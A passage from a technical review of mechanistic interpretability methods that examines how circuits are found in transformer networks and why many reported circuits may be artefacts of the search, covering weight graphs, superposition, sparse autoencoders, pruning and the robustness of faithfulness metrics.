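The products have a different problem, which is that they have far fewer degrees of freedom than entries. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64. Its two factors have $2\times768\times64=98{,}304$ entries, and the free choice of $M$ makes 4,096 of those redundant, so the product has 94,208 degrees of freedom. Wang notes that the effective rank is often far lower than 64.

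The likelihoods of block models, including that of Watanabe and colleagues, treat edges as independent once the groups are known. If six entries of a matrix carry about as much information as one independent observation, this kind of likelihood will make the inferred groups seem far more certain than they are.

A rank-one matrix can have block structure that arises only by chance. Let $W_{ij}=u_iv_j$, where the 100 values $u_i$ and 100 values $v_j$ are random. An entry is positive exactly when $u_i$ and $v_j$ have the same sign, so sorting the rows by the sign of $u_i$ and the columns by the sign of $v_j$ gives four blocks, each with entries of only one sign. A block model that allows for signs would fit these blocks perfectly and count all 10,000 entries as separate evidence for them, although the whole pattern comes from the signs of 200 random numbers. At rank 64 the effect is weaker but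 doesn't disappear.

Making each attention head a single node avoids counting its matrix entries separately. For a graph of individual entries, the null model should have the same rank and singular values as the trained matrix. Shuffling the entries destroys the low rank, so almost any low-rank matrix would look structured compared with a shuffled one.

### What absolute values hide

Normalised cuts and modularity need edge weights that aren't negative, so researchers usually take absolute values. Consider two small networks that send an input $x$ to an output through two ReLU neurons:

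| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Total path strength with absolute values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 4 and −4 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 1 and −1 | 4 and −4 | 8 | $4x$ |

In the first network, the two neurons always cancel each other. In the second, one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative inputs, so the signal gets through. Both networks have the same graph if the signs of the weights are removed.

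Keeping the signs of the weights fixes the first case but not the second. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives $4-4=0$ for the first network, which is correct. For the second it gives $4+4=8$, twice the true slope, because only one of the neurons is active at a time.

The weighted block model and the 2018 version of Watanabe's method keep the signs. Wang's score has no sign, so its map can't show whether one neuron excites or suppresses another.

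### Units that connect to almost everything

A few units often have far more connections than the rest. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, most heads in the first two layers have outputs that many later heads read, while most heads in the middle and later layers read from many earlier ones. In an undirected graph, a head with 30 outgoing edges and 2 incoming ones has the same degree as a head with 2 outgoing and 30 incoming, so a degree correction for a weight graph needs two factors per head, one for each direction.

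The architecture also creates part of this pattern. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can write to 132 later heads, while a head in the second-to-last layer can write to only 12, so the fair way to compare heads is by the share of their possible edges that they use. Wang doesn't select edges for token embeddings, because nearly every head reads them and no sparse set stands out.

Hubs also occur in graphs built from activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and found 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so the researchers removed them by hand as uninformative about any particular task. Removing them makes the circuits easier to read, but a unit that never varies can still be necessary, as zeroing neuron A in the four-neuron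 network showed.

### Three features in two dimensions

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, a grouping of its units can't match a grouping of its features. The smallest useful case has three features in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The first dimension carries part of all three features and the second carries part of two, so each dimension belongs to several groups, which clustering can't represent. In the graph that joins features to dimensions, the lowest normalised cut groups $f_1$ with the first dimension and both $f_2$ and $f_3$ with the second, even if $f_2$ and $f_3$ are unrelated.

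Now let the next layer have three ReLU neurons, each reading along the direction of one feature. The weights from features to neurons are the dot products

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three of these weights are intended. The other six are interference weights, which exist only because the features' directions overlap, and they make up half of the total absolute weight.

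How much the six interference edges matter depends on the inputs. If only $f_1$ is active, with strength 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLUs turn the negative sums into zeros, so the layer recovers the feature perfectly. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active at strength 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their vectors add up to zero, and so do the outputs. Superposition therefore works when features are rarely active together, because the interference edges then cause almost no error, but the weight graph doesn't show how often features are active together.

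The interference adds up in a large model. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. With 32,768 features in random directions, a neuron that should read only one of them would have interference weights totalling about 940, compared with 1 for the intended connection. But each interference weight is small, and by Wang's formula the chance that a single pair exceeds 0.2 is about 2 in 100 million. If features pointed in random directions, a threshold would therefore remove the interference and keep strong edges, though it would also remove weak but real ones. However, related features probably overlap much more than random ones.

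### Can circuits be sparse without new features?

The standard way to handle superposition is to replace neurons with SAE features. Arora and colleagues question whether this is necessary for finding small circuits. They used a benchmark in which Llama 3.1 8B must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verb scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, fixed the rest at their means, and tested the result on held-out sentences.

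Circuit size depends heavily on the choice of unit. Earlier comparisons usually used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together and written them to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special status that output channels lack. This fits the problem of arbitrary bases, since the components that read the output channels can undo a rotation of them, whereas rotating the neurons usually changes the function the network computes.

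With integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. RelP closed the gap. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's gate at their values on the current input, which makes the rest of the computation linear except for the product of two sums in each gated neuron. For a product $ab$, multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives $2ab$, so RelP halves the gradients there. About 200 neurons found with RelP were close to perfect on tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The model has 458,752 neurons, but the count of 200 includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears in the circuit. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

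The result is strong evidence that a circuit search should try neurons before training a dictionary. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because a neuron in a small circuit for one task can also be used in other tasks. For example, the highest-scoring neuron at the last token in one of the agreement tasks responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

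The edges are also much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the verb-score difference. They call this 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000. By comparison, 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges among them. The two tests differ in some details, but ranking neurons seems to give a smaller graph than ranking edges.

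People also still have to interpret the result. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing those of the sixth, for the general idea of a state, did not. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

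### Edges that take account of the inputs

A weight is fixed, but the signal passing through it varies with the text the model reads. Part of this variation comes from layer normalisation. Wang builds its fixed part into the weights, but layer normalisation also divides every component's input by the standard deviation of the residual stream, which differs between tokens. This scales all the edges into any one component equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Over several layers, however, the differences between tokens multiply. If the standard deviation is 2 for one token and 10 for another at each of three successive layers, the same path is 125 times as strong for the first token.

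The simplest repair is to multiply each edge's gradient by the activation of its source. This makes an edge immune to rescaling of the source, because an activation that is ten times as large has a gradient a tenth as large. Rescaling the target still changes the result. Arora and colleagues deal with this by dividing by the target's activation $v_t$ and multiplying by the target's own estimated effect on the answer, $a_t$:

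$$\text{flow}_{s\to t}=\frac{v_s}{v_t}\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}\;a_t .$$

The result estimates how much of the answer's score passes through the edge, and it is the same however either neuron is scaled.

Weighting edges by activations doesn't necessarily find the ones that matter for a task. In the four-neuron network, A's edge still looks stronger than B's because A always contributes 10 to D, while B contributes 0 or 2. Subtracting each neuron's mean activation solves this, because A's contribution becomes 0 and B's becomes −1 or 1.

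Averaging B's contributions over the prompts would then also give zero. A graph should reflect cancellation between paths on the same input, which is real, but not cancellation between different inputs, which comes only from the averaging. Using the root mean square, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, avoids cancellation between inputs.

### The local interaction basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combined these ideas with a new choice of nodes. The method first subtracts the mean from a layer's activations, finds their principal components, drops those with very little variance, and rescales the rest to have equal variance. After these steps, any two versions of the network that differed by an invertible change of basis differ only by a rotation.

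The second step fixes the rotation. For every input, the method computes the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions. It stacks these matrices, takes their singular value decomposition, and uses the right singular vectors as the new nodes. Directions with singular values near zero have almost no effect on the next layer and can be removed, even if activations vary a lot along them. The method scales the remaining directions by their singular values. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. Each edge's weight is the root mean square, over the data, of its integrated-gradient attribution.

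To measure sparsity, the researchers removed the weakest edges until performance fell by a set amount, and compared the results with those for ordinary principal components:

| Network | Edges needed in the local interaction basis |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Fewer in every layer of all five networks |
| Modular addition, attention layer | Fewer in all five networks |
| Modular addition, MLP layer | Fewer in three of five networks |
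| GPT-2 small | 5–20% of all edges in both bases, with a small and noisy advantage |

In one of the image classifiers, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the researchers understood what the direction does. However, these networks were weak classifiers, only somewhat better than logistic regression on the pixels.

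Clustering the new graphs was less successful. In one addition network, chosen because it was the simplest, the groups mostly matched the different frequencies the network uses to add numbers. The researchers had tuned the clustering for this example, and the groups were less clear in the other networks.

The method largely failed on GPT-2 small. Removing 80–95% of the edges raised the loss by up to 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a large increase. Between two layers with 768 directions each, keeping even 5% of the edges would leave about 29,000. Most of the directions they examined were hard to interpret, apart from four that track a token's position. Layer normalisation also produced an unavoidable hub, because its variance depends on every input direction and rescales every output direction. They conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable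 to large language models.

A likely reason is that the method allows no more features than dimensions. It can undo an arbitrary change of basis, but if three features share two dimensions, no choice of two directions gives each feature its own node.

### Features trained to have few connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, drop that restriction. Ordinary SAEs make activations sparse, but the connections between two sets of features can still be dense. Farnik and colleagues train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and penalise the connections between them:

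$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are their reconstructions, and $J_{ij}$ is the gradient of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. Each SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features for a token. As with other L1 penalties, rescaling could lower this one without removing an edge, so the decoder's scale has to stay fixed for the penalty to measure sparsity.

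With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens have about a trillion entries. But only $k$ features are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries matter per token, which is 1,024 for the $k=32$ used in the experiments. For a GPT-2-style MLP, these entries are

$$J=E\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W_{\text{in}}\,D ,$$

where $D$ holds the decoder vectors of the active input features, $E$ the encoder vectors of the active output features, and $\phi'$ the slope of each neuron at its current input. The weights are the same for every token, while $\phi'$, $D$ and $E$ depend on the input. Training a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Since two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, the penalty itself adds little.

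In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the connections became much sparser than with ordinary SAEs. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and the features scored about the same on an automatic test of interpretability. The function from input features to output features was close to linear, so a small gradient is a reasonable sign that removing the edge would change little.

Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on transformers with randomly reset weights and got much less sparsity. A flexible enough dictionary might find sparse connections in any network, but this difference suggests that some of the sparsity comes from what the model learned. They call the finding preliminary. Their method covers only one MLP at a time, so it can't yet trace a circuit that passes through attention heads or several layers.

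## How can a real circuit be told from an artefact of the search?

A learned mask, like a flexible dictionary, might find a sparse circuit in almost any network. In 2026, Drori trained weight-sparse transformers like those of Gao and colleagues on simple stories, pruned them to circuits, and compared the circuits with the intact models. Several circuits used mechanisms that the intact models do not use.

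### A circuit for a task the model can't do

In Drori's pronoun task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and must continue with "she". About 10 nodes were enough for a very low loss. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needs a smaller circuit, but anyone who saw only the 30-node circuit would conclude that the model has a mechanism for a task it never learned.

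Circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In the intact model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value channels were close to zero on everything except names. In another circuit, a node had negative values on female names, but in the intact model it had positive values on male names. A third node separated questions from statements only after pruning.

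The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. In a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, the model reads two names and must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned on prompts with one male and one female name, where a circuit can use either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The intact model gets 81% of those prompts right, compared with 89% of the mixed ones, so it can't be relying on that rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

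Drori says that these results show flaws in the pruning algorithm but reveal little about whether sparse training is a good idea. The results are also limited because Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean values. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight Drori thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The circuits of Gao and colleagues may therefore have fewer of these faults, but finding out would require running Drori's checks on them.

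### How a few nodes can get the right answer

A model's score for a word is roughly a sum of pushes from many nodes, and many of these pushes cancel. Pruning selects which ones to keep. Suppose a male name makes each of 10,000 nodes push the score for "is" up or down by a random, normally distributed amount. The total will typically be about 100 times one node's typical push. The 30 strongest upward pushes add up to about 91 times that push. A search that keeps only those 30 nodes can therefore produce nearly as strong a preference as all 10,000 usually do. Keeping the 30 strongest downward pushes instead would reverse the preference. In the intact model, the deleted nodes counteracted the 30 that were kept.

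Layer normalisation makes this easier. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so dividing by its standard deviation enlarges whatever is left. If $c$ is the part of the stream that favours the right answer and $r$ is the length of the rest, the right answer's share after normalisation is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+r^2}} .$$

The share is 0.10 in the full model, where $c=10$ and $r=100$, and 0.20 in the circuit, where $c=1$ and $r=5$. The circuit writes a tenth as much towards the right answer, yet its output favours that answer twice as strongly. Dividing the circuit's $c$ by the full model's $r$ would give a share of only 0.01.

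### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Drori tested frozen normalisation, which takes the divisors from the intact model's run on the same prompt. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in one with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once per model, so lucky or unlucky settings may explain the difference. Freezing prevents pruning from changing the divisors, but these results suggest that it isn't enough by itself to rule out artefacts.

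Another remedy is to restore some of the discarded nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with discarded parts of weight matrices, so that cancelling effects show up. For a circuit, the test multiplies each of the $n$ discarded nodes by its own number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and requires

$$\max_{m\in[0,1]^n} D\big(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_m\big)$$

to be small, where $p_m$ is the output with those settings. Setting every $m_i$ to 0 gives the circuit alone, and setting every $m_i$ to 1 gives the full model.

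Random ablations often miss the worst case, so an adversary is used to pick the most damaging ones. But an adversary with too much freedom can break even a good circuit. For example, 1,000 discarded nodes might carry only noise, with half adding 0.1 to the score, half subtracting 0.1, and the signs changing from prompt to prompt. Restoring a random half of the nodes shifts the score by about 1.6, but an adversary that chooses separately for each prompt can restore all the positive ones and shift it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't exploit noise that varies between them. Drori did not try this test on the pruned circuits.

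Held-out prompts and repeated seeds together exposed the wrong pronoun rule. The held-out prompts have to include cases where the possible rules give different answers. Drori could not have distinguished the two rules with a fresh sample of mixed-gender prompts, because both rules get those right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same search on many randomised copies of the network and comparing their scores with the trained network's. If $b$ of $B$ copies score at least as well as the trained network, the usual p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$, so reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 copies. Drori cites earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks, so a high score may not show that the search found a circuit the network learned.

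Drori did not run this control on the language circuits, but the nonsense task resembles another of the paper's proposals, which is to keep the network and shuffle the labels. Beating random networks would also not settle the main question. The circuit that uses the wrong pronoun rule might well beat them, because a trained network has learned which names are male and which female.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

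To compare circuits, researchers also need a score that doesn't depend too much on how they measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the size of the units, the replacement values and the token positions, and in whether they ablated nodes or edges, removed or restored the signal, and intervened on the circuit or on everything else.

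The ablation method affects the score even for the Mary-and-John circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which originally kept 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at the specified token positions, which most closely matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, gave a median well over 100%. Using values from other prompts instead of mean values lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations gave scores below zero.

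A circuit's score even depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives $2/2.25=89\%$. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gives $(75+200)/2=138\%$. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. On single prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

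Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless. They measure how much the output changes between a corrupted and a clean prompt, and write

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| ,$$

where $Q$ is that change and lower values of $U$ are better. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, $U$ is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.5, $U$ is below 0.4, although the difference is larger. Across prompts, they found that the worst scores usually came with tiny values of $Q_{\text{model}}$. This is a convincing explanation of the outliers, but it doesn't explain why the median moves when researchers switch from nodes to edges.

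Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and a small program compiled with Tracr supports this conclusion. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when the signal is replaced with its value on another input, which changes nothing. ACDC's developers had tested three search methods against circuits defined by zero ablation, although all three methods used or approximated replacement from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues matched the circuits' definition to the methods' ablation and had every method work on edges, all three recovered the circuits of both test programs perfectly. Part of ACDC's earlier advantage therefore came from how the comparison was set up.

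### How many circuits fit one behaviour?

Many circuits may still pass a fixed scoring criterion. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

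These counts are probably higher than the number of real alternatives. A working circuit plus a harmless extra edge counts as another circuit, and the test deletes everything outside the circuit at once, which also let the nonsense circuit pass. Restoring discarded nodes might rule out many of the 85. Training the network on several logic gates together also lowered the number of explanations, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative circuits for each. But the problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, cite work by Chen and colleagues that penalised overlap between circuits and found several faithful ones with little in common for a single language-model task.

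The circuit found can also change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their prompts 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

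Many of these circuits were poor, since on average they disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts. Better evidence comes from one of the tests of search settings, which used the greater-than task in a small Llama model. Six of the seven settings gave about equally good circuits, which disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts. One of these six was the most typical circuit of all seven, yet the other five had overlaps with it of only 0.09 to 0.57.

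Better scoring removes some of this instability. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each small step by the gradient at that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, with a gradient of 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The output therefore changes by 2. EAP-IG gives $1\times(2+0)/2=1$, while the new method gives $1\times2+0\times0=2$. In their tests, the new method's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

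Wu and colleagues think that differences between wordings are a deeper problem. In GPT-2 small, they found that the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This seems to conflict with the earlier resampling study, which found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits for paraphrased prompts. But that study didn't paraphrase the agreement task, and it averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt. If a model does use different circuits for different wordings, an average over templates may describe a circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

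The way two models are compared can also make their circuits look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, then compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each. The overlap was high when the code broke ties by a fixed rule, because such a rule picks the same heads in both models when many heads have equal scores. It fell sharply when the code broke ties at random. For groups of connections, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

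### Consistency and specificity

Tests of sufficiency and necessity don't show whether a circuit recurs across examples or is specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for recurrence and specificity in five models with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, Mary-and-John, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions.

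For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units, as ranked by EAP-IG or RelP, as the example's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of units found in at least half of these example circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples when the task's own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop caused by removing the other five tasks' circuits.

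| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits recur less across examples, but removing the task's own circuit does more damage than removing another's, except on the Mary-and-John task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

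Fixing circuit size at 10% explains some of this. The smaller Gemma models have 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so an example's circuit has about 23 nodes. With EAP-IG, more than 90% of the nodes in these models' task circuits are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, so high consistency and low specificity are almost unavoidable. For neurons, 10% is about 23,000 or more per example, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for a whole task. Most of the 23,000 may be unnecessary neurons that vary from example to example. Li and Subramani also tried circuits of 1%, and neurons were still much less consistent than larger units, but even 1% is over 2,000 neurons.

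Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Among heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone comparing circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

Specific circuits seem to exist in some cases. In the proof-writing models, Sheng and Fu ablated the components that appeared only in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules. This lowered accuracy on those proofs but hardly changed it on single-rule proofs.

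### A checklist for the string-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges for closing a string. It is a good one to check because it is small and other researchers have since studied models from the same work. In the table, "not reported" means that neither Gao and colleagues nor the later papers by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim and by Wu and colleagues seem to describe the test for this circuit.

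| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the circuit do the task alone? | Passed, with mean ablation and rescaled output scores |
| Does removing it damage the task? | Passed by these circuits in general |
| Do its parts have the same role in the intact model? | Partly passed: simple rules explain when two of its weights matter |
| Does it survive replacement with arbitrary values from the training data? | Not reported for this circuit; early circuits did much worse |
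| Does it hold for other wordings? | In doubt: Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different templates of a quote-closing task |
| Do repeated searches find the same circuit? | Not reported |
| Does it work with frozen normalisation? | Not reported |
| Does it survive random or adversarial restoration of deleted nodes? | Not reported |
| Does the same search fail on nonsense tasks and random weights? | Not reported |
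| Does removing it leave other tasks intact? | Not reported |

The third row is the best evidence that pruning didn't create this circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the two quote-detecting weights in the intact model, the kind of check that several of Drori's nodes failed. But their test covers only two of the nine edges.

The result on wordings is less direct, because Wu and colleagues searched for new circuits with their own method and did not test these nine edges. They also found that circuits for different templates overlap more in sparser models, but so do circuits for different tasks. Sparsity may simply make the model reuse the same parts across tasks.

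Restoring deleted nodes would be a good next test, since it needs no new training. A researcher would keep the 12 nodes fixed, switch random subsets of the others back on, and see whether the model still chose the right quotation mark. If the model's choice often changed, the nine edges would describe the pruned network better than the network Gao and colleagues trained.
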